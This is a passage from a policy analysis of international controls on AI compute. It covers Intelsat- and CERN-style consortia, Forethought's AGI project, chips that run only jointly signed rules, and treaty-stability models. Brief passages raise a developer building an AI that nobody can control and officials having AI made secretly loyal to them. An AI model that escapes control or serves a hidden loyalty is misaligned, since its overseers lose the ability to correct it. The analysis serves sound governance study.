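Trump's words plainly exclude a UN agency that could overrule Washington, but they may leave room for some agreement with China. An arrangement between two governments, each with a veto, looks more like Cold War arms control than global regulation. But the draft treaty would let a Chinese inspector in Texas refuse permission for an American training run, and its drafters admit that it would give up the American lead in AI. Trump is unlikely to accept those terms from a rival when he already rejects global rules.

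China has not offered to open its data centres either, although it says it supports international cooperation and has founded an organisation in Shanghai to promote it. In 2025 its officials treated the possibility of location tracking in Nvidia's chips as a security threat. China is behind, so it might gain from a freeze on training, but the United States would still have many times more chips if the treaty later collapsed. Each government would want the other to open up first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

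Scher and colleagues propose working up to their treaty in stages, beginning with confidence-building measures. The incident channel could be one of these, and an exchange of lists of the largest data centres could be another. Each country can already see the other's largest data centres from space, so it could check the other's list without sending inspectors, and neither would have to reveal what its chips were doing.

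## A jointly owned consortium on the model of Intelsat or CERN

Some proposals go further than having international inspectors check how others use their chips. Several governments would buy chips together, train the most advanced AI in their own data centres and share the results. The consortium's voting rules would largely determine who controlled its compute. Every member state has one vote at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whereas at Intelsat, which ran a global network of communications satellites, members that invested more had more votes.

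### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

In 1962 Congress authorized the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that was to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. Communications companies owned half its shares and the public owned the rest. The President appointed three of its 15 directors. In August 1964 COMSAT and its foreign counterparts, mostly state telephone and postal authorities, founded Intelsat to own the satellites jointly, under a treaty between their governments. Eleven countries took part at first, according to COMSAT (1978).

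Each member had a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, and 0.05% for the Vatican. Quotas were based on each country's expected use of the satellites, estimated from its telephone traffic. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford research group Forethought, notes that very long-distance domestic calls counted too, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

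With 61%, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. On fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it also needed other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members had not decided within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these matters, and the European members could no longer block a decision that those three countries supported. Nothing on the list could pass without the United States. Later members could hold no more than 17% in total, which kept the American share above half:

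61% × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

COMSAT had a conflict of interest, because it cast the American votes on Intelsat's governing committee and also managed the satellites for that committee. To limit the danger, the agreement required COMSAT to get other members' votes to set its fee as manager, and it let committee members inspect COMSAT's accounts and demand the information they needed for their work. The members also promised to set up an impartial tribunal for legal disputes, but the agreement creating it was still not in force when Britain published the text in 1966.

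The 1964 arrangements were temporary. European governments had accepted American dominance partly because the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when they expected to be stronger. The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973. No governor on the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much the member they represented used the satellites. Important decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their shares. A member with 40% could therefore prevent a two-thirds majority, but it needed at least three other governors on its side to block a decision entirely. COMSAT also had to hand over management by 1979.

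The new agreement also gave smaller countries and outsiders some rights. Each state had one vote in an assembly that decided on amendments and heard members' complaints, but could only make recommendations on general policy. Customers outside Intelsat could complain to a separate meeting of the operators, and everyone paid the same rate for the same service.

Intelsat achieved worldwide coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and had almost no competition in international satellite communications for over a decade. It then lost some of its business to domestic and regional satellites, and later to fibre-optic cables. With the Cold War over, the United States no longer needed satellites to win support in developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

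### Why the American majority shrank

Forethought treats Intelsat as evidence that a powerful country may choose to share a valuable technology. The United States could have built the system alone but preferred a joint one, partly to gain influence in developing countries ahead of the Soviet Union, and partly because AT&T was planning its own network, which would mainly have served rich countries. Negotiations took only about two years because the United States dealt with a small group of allies and left the most difficult questions for a later permanent agreement.

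Forethought suggests a similar approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work as well as the most capable people. A few allies would sign a temporary agreement with weighted votes, and important decisions would need more than a simple majority. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have far more military value than communications satellites and that private companies own almost all the chips. The United States also depends on Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers, which would give its allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964 but might slow negotiations.

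The comparison with Intelsat is weakest on the promise to renegotiate. In the 1960s both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, and it did. France and Germany launched their own regional satellite in 1974, on an American rocket, and by 1979 Europe had a rocket of its own. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance in AI grows. Building AGI might make the consortium's largest member much stronger than it was at the start. If the members also agreed not to build rival systems, the allies would lose the alternative that helped them bargain over Intelsat.

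### CERN and the proposals named after it

Twelve European countries founded CERN in the 1950s because particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Members contribute according to national income but have equal votes in its Council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as Slovakia.

Large contributors can accept this because CERN's decisions don't threaten them. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the organization to make its results public. A government that loses a vote on the next accelerator may waste some money, but its rivals don't gain a weapon. An AI laboratory that made all its results public would give its most dangerous models to anyone with enough chips to run them.

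People use "CERN for AI" to mean very different things, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), by the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, calls for scientists to respond together after OpenAI announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem. A shared research centre could give universities an alternative to renting computing power from cloud companies, and it wouldn't need authority over chips owned by others.

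Other proposals would give one laboratory a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023 that would be the only institution in the world allowed to do so. CERN has never had such a monopoly, since any country may build an accelerator. The United States would also find it much harder to accept equal votes in a laboratory with a monopoly. It kept the first Intelsat negotiations away from the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country.

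### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the most advanced AI is too useful to armed forces, and too easy to steal, for rivals to develop it together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an American-led partnership with democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, ASML, Google and Anthropic. The partnership would start with a pilot project, invest more as results came in, and later absorb the remaining projects.

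Belfield argues for the partnership on the basis of cost. In 2024 he estimated that a leading training run cost $10–100 million, counting only the part of the chips' cost that the run used up, and expected this to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. Buying the whole cluster costs roughly ten times as much. Allies could share that expense and contribute talent and chipmaking equipment. He would include the companies because they already have most of the chips and are willing to invest.

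Belfield prefers the programme for the F-35 fighter aircraft to CERN as a model. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 for the United States and its allies, who joined in three tiers based on how much they paid. A country's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. A junior partner may also have little protection. The United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion.

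The partnership is one of four institutions in Belfield's plan. The other three would regulate everyone else:

- **National regulation** would require developers to notify their government before very large training runs and eventually, perhaps, to get its approval.
- **An International AI Agency** would monitor how each country applied these rules, and could later inspect data centres.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement** would let a country import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation.

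Access to chips would be the reward for cooperating with any of them. This could work, but the United States and its allies would then both own the largest AI project and control the supply of chips to countries that might want to compete with it. To prevent abuse, the agency would need the power to certify a competitor even if the United States and its allies objected.

Belfield uses his own judgement to rank private, national and allied projects on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. He argues that it would resist misuse because several democratic governments would make decisions together, but this would help only if the allies could stop the United States from taking actions they opposed.

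### What a share of the votes is worth

Suppose five members, A to E, hold 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5% of the votes. The table shows the smallest combinations that can pass or block a decision.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | A with any other member | A alone, or B, C, D and E together |
| At least two-thirds | A and B; A, C and D; or A, C and E | A alone; B and C; or B, D and E |

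A has exactly half the votes, so it needs one ally for a simple majority, and E's 5% is as useful to it as B's 20%. With one more percentage point, A could pass anything alone. If a two-thirds majority is required, A and C fall just short with 65% and need either D or E, which have equal influence even though D pays twice as much.

Raising the voting threshold lets members B and C stop A together, but A keeps its veto. If A wanted to continue a dangerous training run, A could block a vote to stop it. The others would be safer if training stopped automatically at agreed points and could restart only after a two-thirds vote.

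Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a more detailed plan for a project with weighted voting. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI, and would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its permission.

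| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries that keep the project's rules | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States would have enough votes to win simple majority decisions on its own. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree. The founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely enough to pass a major decision if all other members opposed it.

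That is a real constraint, but the details could weaken it. Companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the project left those shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or about 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Only the requirement for agreement among the founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty text at the end of the note omits that requirement. The draft also doesn't list starting a larger training run as a major decision, so the United States could decide to start one alone, provided the run followed a safety policy that two-thirds had approved.

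Forethought also proposes physical protection against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its models so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders, if engineers can make this work. These measures would be more useful than votes if the American government took over the data centres on its territory. But the note leaves open whether one leader could use the switches alone. If so, New Zealand alone could stop the whole project, and if several leaders had to agree, they might act too late.

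### One project or several

Supporters of a single project hope it would reduce racing. A company that fears a competitor may skip safety tests, but a project with no Western rival could take more time. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) acknowledges this but argues that the benefit would probably be limited, since governments could also restrain several companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish research to look more responsible than their rivals.

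The effect on China is harder to predict. By combining their chips, Western countries might get further ahead of China and be able to pause at a dangerous stage, but China might respond by combining its own chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

A single project looks easier to guard than several, and it could have the best protection a government can provide. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. Governments could instead require several companies to meet the same security standards. Forethought expects a single project's models to be harder to steal but thinks foreign governments would try harder to steal them, and it doesn't say which effect would be larger.

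The best argument against a single project is that it would make power easier to abuse. Competing laboratories can often recognise misconduct that outsiders would miss, and they have a commercial reason to expose it. If the only advanced project belonged to the government, a small group of officials could more easily have its developers make the AI secretly loyal to them. The public might also lose access to the best models, because a monopoly has less reason to sell them. A legislature could require independent checks and fair access, but the project might ignore these rules once it was powerful enough. The 2024 paper therefore concludes that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain.

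One reply is that each additional project is another chance for somebody to build an AI that nobody can control. If a careful developer succeeds, a careless one may still cause a disaster three months later. This is a strong argument for limiting who may attempt the largest training runs, but a regulator could do that by approving or refusing each run, without owning the chips. Another way to reduce the danger is to have the central project do only the expensive initial training and safety testing, while competing companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought itself suggests this, but says it has not seen a design nearly strong enough to control a project with that much power.

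Forethought's 2026 note tentatively argues for an international project over the realistic alternatives, while acknowledging the risk of concentrated power. Its case is most convincing against a project run by the American government alone, because allies with votes and off switches could at least obstruct a takeover. It is less convincing against several well-regulated companies, which already provide some rivalry. The consortium's founders would have to give up that rivalry before they knew whether their checks on the United States worked.

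Countries outside the founding group would have little say. Under the 2026 plan, those that kept the rules would receive part of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Half of the 10% reserve would be split equally among countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, Kenya would own about 0.06% of the project. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. A country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also argues for giving outsiders credible reassurances, but a country like Kenya would have no obvious way to enforce them against the owners of the world's most powerful AI.

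China could join the 2026 project as an ordinary member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that more likely. But the United States would largely control the project, and China would have to stop its own largest training runs. If China refused, it could continue training with the chips it had, and the members' monopoly would depend on keeping it from getting many more.

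## Chips that obey only rules signed by several states

The members of Forethought's consortium would own data centres together and use votes and off switches to restrain the largest member. Other researchers propose building similar checks into AI chips. Companies and governments would keep their own data centres, but the chips in them would accept new rules only if several states had signed the rules.

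### From nuclear locks to signed training runs

Sastry and colleagues described a simple version in 2024, which they called multiparty control. Before a very large training run, the developer would need approval from several parties, such as regulators, auditors or an international body. Each would approve the run with a signing key, a secret number that produces signatures others can check but not forge. The chips would start the run only if every party had signed.

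The precedent for these chips is the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that several authorised people must help to open. It protects against a mistake or a rogue decision by one officer, but those people all answer to the same government. President Kennedy ordered such locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed in NATO countries, and the United States kept the codes. The locks therefore gave one state control over hardware on its allies' territory, which is closer to an American export licence than to control shared among states.

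Signing each run separately also requires the signers to know what they are approving, but the developer may not want rivals to see its plans. And any signer could veto harmless or useful work. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

### What the guarantee processor does

Under a more developed proposal, states would sign general rules and the chips would apply them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small second computer called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could record the work, encrypt the results or stop the chip.

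The second report, Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), shows how thousands of these processors could jointly enforce a limit on training compute:

1. Each processor counts the FLOP that its own chip performs.
2. When the chip sends results to another chip, the processor attaches a list of all the chips that contributed and the FLOP each one performed.
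3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher number.
4. If the total exceeds the limit, the processor stops the work.

The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but a processor that kept only a running total would add A's 2,000 a second time and get 5,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data AI chips already exchange.

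The processor could also sign a statement that a model had used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design. That would remove much of the need for foreign inspectors to read a developer's code, which they would do under the draft treaty.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which may be enough if states only want honest reports. To enforce a rule, the enclosure must also permanently disable the chip in response to tampering. Otherwise the owner could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

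Even in a perfect enclosure, a processor could not detect why someone wanted a result. A model that searches a bank's software for weaknesses does the same calculations whether the user is one of the bank's engineers or a thief.

### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

The third report, Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), compares two ways for states to use these chips.

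In a verification agreement, the chips would run any program. States would agree on limits and use the guarantee processors to prove they were complying. A state could prove it had not trained a forbidden model by accounting for everything its chips had done and showing that this added up to their full capacity. It could stop providing proof at any time, but the others would notice and could retaliate, most obviously by dropping their own limits. They would have more trouble with a government that claimed to have lost some chips and secretly kept using them.

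In a ruleset agreement, the chips would block forbidden work even if they were stolen. No state could leave the agreement immediately, because it could not change the rules on its existing chips without the others. A state with its own chip factories could start making unrestricted chips, but the others would have time to react. The main technical difficulty is that a computer can apply only precise rules. It can enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody yet knows how to write a program that recognises every dangerous model.

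Petrie and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which owners would lock their own chips into a rule for a fixed period, perhaps in exchange for the same commitment from a rival. If both sides promised to renew well before the period ended, a missed renewal would serve as a warning. Neither side would have to accept rules from an outside body.

Chips that enforce rules would give a great deal of power to whoever could change those rules. The number of signatures required for a change therefore matters much more than it would for verification, which would give governments little new power over the chips' owners.

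### Who has to sign a new rule

Each signing key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. The guarantee processor would store the public keys of all the signers. When an update arrived, it would check each signature, ignore duplicates and install the update if the number of valid signatures reached the required minimum, called the quorum.

If five states each hold one key and a rule needs k signatures, any k states can impose the rule and any 6 − k can block it.

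| Signatures required | States needed to impose a rule | States needed to block a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie focus on the last arrangement, in which every signer must approve. They call the signers "approvers" and expect them to be a few major states or blocs. Unanimity makes it hard for anyone to use the rules for a political purpose that the others oppose. But it also lets the government least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be, and agreement may come too slowly for a fast-moving technology.

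A bloc of smaller states could share one approver's key. That would give Kenya more influence than under the draft treaty, whose Council would start with only the United States and China. But the bloc would need its own voting rule, and the other members could outvote Kenya.

If signatures from four of the five states were enough, no single state could block a necessary rule. But four states could slow down a type of chip used mainly by the fifth, or threaten to do so until it shared its technology. The United States and China would therefore probably insist on vetoes. However, Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might accept a supermajority rule because it could restrain a state that had become dangerously powerful, provided they didn't know in advance which of them that would be.

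The quorum could vary with the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that replacing the software completely could require a large majority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within an agreed range. An update could also change the list of signers. If three signatures were enough for that, three states could remove the other two and control the chips alone. Changing the list should therefore require more signatures than changing an ordinary rule, and probably all five.

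### Rules with an expiry date

An owner who disliked a new rule might refuse to install it. To prevent this, each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, measured by a clock inside the enclosure, and a chip without current rules would lock.

Because the rules expire, requiring all five states to sign every update would let any one of them stop every chip by refusing to sign until the old rules ran out. It could use that threat to demand concessions on an unrelated issue. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of states, such as a majority, extend the existing rules when the five could not agree on new ones.

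The number of signatures needed to extend a rule creates its own risks. If one were enough, a state could publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. If three of the five approvers had to sign, no state could do this alone, but any three could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. With only three approvers and a majority rule, two could stop them.

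Chips could report which rules they were running, though this would not help if their owner claimed to have lost the chips. Each state could also keep its signing key in a sealed device that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting sets of rules. Aarne and Petrie say this needs further research.

Some people might welcome the power to stop everything, because AI development could then continue only while all the major states consented. Aarne and Petrie think this power would be more practical if it applied only to chips used to develop AI, so that chips running finished models in hospitals and other essential services kept working.

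### Why operating licences need the opposite rule

The rules discussed so far would apply to everyone. But an operating licence, like those Foster wants Congress to require, can apply to one chip, so whoever issues it can single out an owner. Several states could share this power too, though requiring more signatures would have the opposite effect here and make a chip easier to stop, because any one state could withhold a signature the chip needs to keep running.

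| Licences a chip needs, with five issuing states | States that must refuse before it stops |
|---|---|
| Any 1 | 5 |
| Any 3 | 3 |
| All 5 | 1 |

Suppose a Brazilian hospital's chips need a licence from any one of five governments, including the United States. If the United States refuses to renew the licence during a trade dispute, the hospital can ask one of the other four. The chips would stop working only if all five refused. The governments could still disable stolen chips, which all five might want to do, and the hospital could keep running its chips without waiting for a court to step in.

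The same design does little to restrain the five governments. If one of them wanted a company on its territory to carry out a forbidden training run, it could keep issuing the licence even if the others objected. Petrie and colleagues mention requiring licences from a majority or all of the issuing states instead, which would restrain governments better but leave the hospital more exposed. States could avoid some of this trade-off by using the signed rules to block forbidden training runs everywhere and using one-state licences only to disable stolen chips.

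Neither version would make a government explain its refusal. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the need for several states to agree is a check. It would become part of an accountable system only if someone could also question the refusal and impose consequences for an unjustified one.

### Computation that nobody could forbid

The designers suggest a permanent set of basic permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights, to limit the harm if a chip loses its licence or its rules expire. The chip would then fall back on these permissions instead of stopping.

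One permission could cover small groups of chips with slow connections to the outside world, since dangerous users could probably get that much unrestricted computing power anyway. Another could cover finished models the authorities had approved as safe. The Brazilian hospital could then keep using its software even if all five governments turned against it, as long as the software had been approved or ran on few enough chips.

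Making the basic permissions permanent is also a weakness, because governments could not force owners to install a correction if the designers made a mistake or an approved model later turned out to be dangerous. The permissions would have to be broad enough to protect people without undermining the rules. Aarne and Petrie doubt that early versions of the hardware could include such permissions.

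States might also want to limit what future rules could contain. An obvious choice would be to ban rules that discriminate against one country, but nobody knows how to turn "discriminate" into a test that a chip can apply. It would be easier to require that updates only loosen restrictions. Letting owners choose whether to install updates would have nearly the same effect, because most would install only those that gave them more freedom.

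Such a system would have to start out very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting it after a serious accident, banning all computing above a moderate amount and then adding exceptions as they learned what was safe. Owners would not have to fear harsher rules later, but governments could not tighten the original rules if they failed to cover a danger.

### Whether states would keep the agreement

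Critics of AI treaties argue that cheating would be too tempting. Aarne and Petrie answer with a simple model of two rival powers. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side discovers that the other has cheated, both race to build more powerful AI. The model uses these values:

- If both sides keep the agreement, each gets 1.
- The winner of a race gets 1.5.
- The loser gets 0, and both get 0 if the race ends in catastrophe.
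- The chance of catastrophe in a race is 10%.

If P is the first cheat's chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, then:

expected value of cheating = 1.5 × (1 − 0.1) × P = 1.35 × P

Keeping the agreement is better as long as the value of cheating is less than 1, which requires P to be below about 74%. The reports' main text gives the limit as 75%, but at exactly 75% cheating is worth 1.0125, slightly more than honesty. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep P much closer to 50%, where cheating is worth only 0.675.

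Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A government content with its present position might value winning at little more than 1, while one that wanted as much territory and wealth as possible might value it at between 2 and 10. The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because a race without coordination should be more dangerous and could cause a war between great powers.

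The same formula shows how much the result depends on these choices.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | The agreement holds if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | One third | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, a government would prefer a race even if cheating gave it no head start. The argument therefore works only for governments that care much more about keeping what they have than about dominating their rival.

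Aarne and Petrie admit that the model treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction. Most governments would surely disagree. If losing were worth 0.2, the limit in the standard case would fall from 74% to about 70%.

The model also assumes that both sides start out equal, but the United States has many times more computing power than China. A leading power with an 80% chance of winning would reject the agreement at a 10% risk of catastrophe, and would prefer to join only if it put the risk above about 17%. The weaker side could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

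### The state that escapes and blocks the repair

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification agreement would probably last longer than rules enforced by the chips, even though enforced rules look harder to break. If one side cheated on a verification agreement, the other could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. Under enforced rules, a state that found a way to free its chips would have a better chance of winning, because its rivals' chips would still obey the rules. However, the collapse of a verification agreement could start a sudden and very dangerous race, because everyone would already have the hardware for it.

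Aarne and Petrie's main worry about enforced rules is that a state that cheats might also be able to veto changes to them. Suppose one of the five states secretly frees a large number of its chips from the rules. The other four want to change the rules so that they can keep up, but the cheating state refuses to sign, and any change needs all five signatures. That requirement is meant to prevent abuse, but here it protects the state that cheated. Aarne and Petrie say that even the possibility of this could make the agreement unacceptable to many important states.

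If three states could extend the old rules, the honest states' chips would keep running, but under the old restrictions. A quorum of four would let the honest states change the rules without the cheat, but it would also let any four states impose rules on an innocent fifth, which is why the major powers would want vetoes. No quorum can both stop a cheat from blocking new rules and protect an innocent state from the other four.

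### A chip that rivals could trust

States would also have to trust the hardware. In 2025 China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip that had no guarantee processor, and it would be very unlikely to accept a guarantee processor that an American company had designed alone. American officials would be equally suspicious of a Chinese design.

The quickest solution would be for experts from both sides to examine an existing design. But commercial designers often have to hurry and rarely plan for an attack by a major government. Even a published design can arouse suspicion. Some cryptographers think that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened encryption standards that anyone could read. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that states may eventually want their engineers to develop a new design together and justify every choice to one another.

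If the two sides could not cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor and put both in every enclosure. The chip would work only if the two processors gave the same answers, so a secret weakness in one would not be enough to evade the rules. Other countries could trust the result as long as they believed the two sides were not colluding. But either side might be able to stop the chips by making its processor give different answers. Three processors with a majority vote would reduce this risk, though the states would then have to agree on who made the third.

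The work of building the enclosures is easier to divide. Each side could build the enclosures for the other side's chips, since it would want them to be strong.

A trustworthy design is of little use if someone changes it in the factory. Aarne and Petrie would put representatives of each major bloc in the factories, have independent laboratories test every guarantee processor, and select one finished device in 1,000 at random for a much more thorough examination. If a saboteur has altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

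1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance of detection rises to over 99% for 5,000 altered devices but falls to about 10% for 100. These figures assume that the examiners recognise every altered device they inspect. The check would work best against someone trying to equip a large secret training project. It would do little to find a single altered device, which could be enough to leak a valuable model. The factories would also distribute devices to customers at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy a bad batch.

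After chips are sold, inspectors would still need a register of them and access to data centres, much as in the treaty proposals. Aarne and Petrie hope that enforced rules could eventually make most of this tracking unnecessary, but only once states were highly confident in the enclosures.

### How far the hardware has come

Many of the parts already exist in simpler forms. Computers routinely check a manufacturer's signature before installing new firmware. Intel sells digital licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites as an example of licensing already in commercial use. The same paper calls research on licensing hardware for AI "nascent".

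Tamper-responsive enclosures exist for small security devices. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. But AI chips give off far more heat, and it is unclear whether even these devices would resist a determined government.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole system. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip compute metering, including designs with a guarantee processor, as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Researchers have built a partial prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is much less than checking everything that enters and leaves the chip. Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how much this checking would slow the chip down.

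Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too slow for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread. Until then, developers could use the millions of existing chips that have no guarantee processor.

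The three reports originally aimed for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for hardware built into the chip. Petrie and Aarne also describe a faster route, in which engineers could replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because it carries the data that chips in different servers exchange during a large training run. They could then add tamper-evident seals and cameras to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne suggest a $10 million to $100 million research programme and think a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years.

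That would be enough for an early verification agreement but not for rules that the chips themselves enforce. Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence anyway, as the IAEA does with its seals, instead of waiting for an enclosure that nobody can break.

The plan is easiest to carry out while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this period could end before the hardware is ready. If China can make enough advanced chips of its own by then, guarantee processors in Nvidia's products will not restrain Chinese developers unless China agrees to install them in those chips too.

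## How the arrangements compare, and how each can be abused

Jointly signed rules could restrain governments far better than an export licence does, but the chips that would enforce them don't exist yet. The table compares all eight arrangements on five questions. The inspectorate row follows the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the consortium row follows Forethought's 2026 plan.

| Arrangement | Who appoints and removes the deciders | Who sees what they do | Who can appeal | What stops misuse under way | What outsiders can do |
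|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | American voters, through the President | Congress, often months late | Applicants, to the head of BIS | Little, short of a new law | Comment on rules |
| Tracking by Nvidia | Shareholders, through the board | Mainly Nvidia | Nobody independent hears appeals | Investigators, slowly | Buy other chips |
| Cloud companies and the accord | Shareholders, through the boards | Auditors the companies choose | Customers, to ordinary courts | Very little | Change provider or sue |
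| EU compute threshold | Member governments and the European Parliament | Parliament, member states and courts | Developers, to EU courts | A court can suspend a decision | Complain to the AI Office |
| Pax Silica and WAICO | Member governments | Mostly member governments | No known procedure | Members can refuse to cooperate | Ask to join |
| International inspectorate | The United States and China | The United States and China | No independent body | Either power's veto | Complain and attend reviews |
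| Joint consortium | Founding governments | Larger investors, on the board | Not settled | Votes and off switches | Share profits without a board seat |
| Jointly signed chips | Governments that hold keys | Governments that hold keys | Not settled | A withheld signature | Rely on any permanent permissions |

### Where the differences matter

BIS put its November 2026 rule into effect three days after issuing it. Five states that all had to sign might never have agreed on one. Speed is useful against a thief who can start using stolen chips at once, but it also lets a single official do harm before anyone can object. One way to keep some of the speed and limit the harm is to make urgent decisions temporary, like the Director-General's emergency changes under the draft treaty. BIS could similarly be allowed to hold up a shipment briefly, but need another body's consent to hold it longer. This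 would be much less suitable for chips already in use in a hospital, where even a one-day interruption could be too long.

The bodies with the most power to enforce rules give the least say to the people they affect. American officials can block a chip sale in Malaysia and prosecute smugglers, but Malaysians don't elect them. Kenya's vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as America's, but the Assembly has no chips to withhold. A government that controls something others need can set terms without asking them, so it has little reason to give them a say. The EU comes closest to combining enforcement with a say for those affected, because it can fine foreign developers and they can challenge it in court, though this protects companies better than the public.

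Nvidia and the cloud companies know the most about chips and their users, but they earn money from both. The EU's AI Office has no such financial interest, but it may not have enough staff. Sastry and colleagues suggest dividing the work. A regulator would decide who may use very large amounts of compute, and the cloud company would carry out the decision, much as internet companies take illegal drug markets offline. The cloud company would have less opportunity to approve a customer because it is profitable. The regulator would still depend on the company's records, so it would need to check some of them itself.

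The available technology also suits some controllers better than others. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for four settings, from national regulation to a worldwide treaty. National regulators could already use cloud companies' records and reporting requirements, and identity checks are nearly ready. Inspectors could visit data centres under a treaty, but most of the other tools rivals would need to check each other, such as meters inside chips, require years of research. Ansari therefore recommends starting with national rules, then adding agreements between pairs of states and finally a treaty with inspectors.

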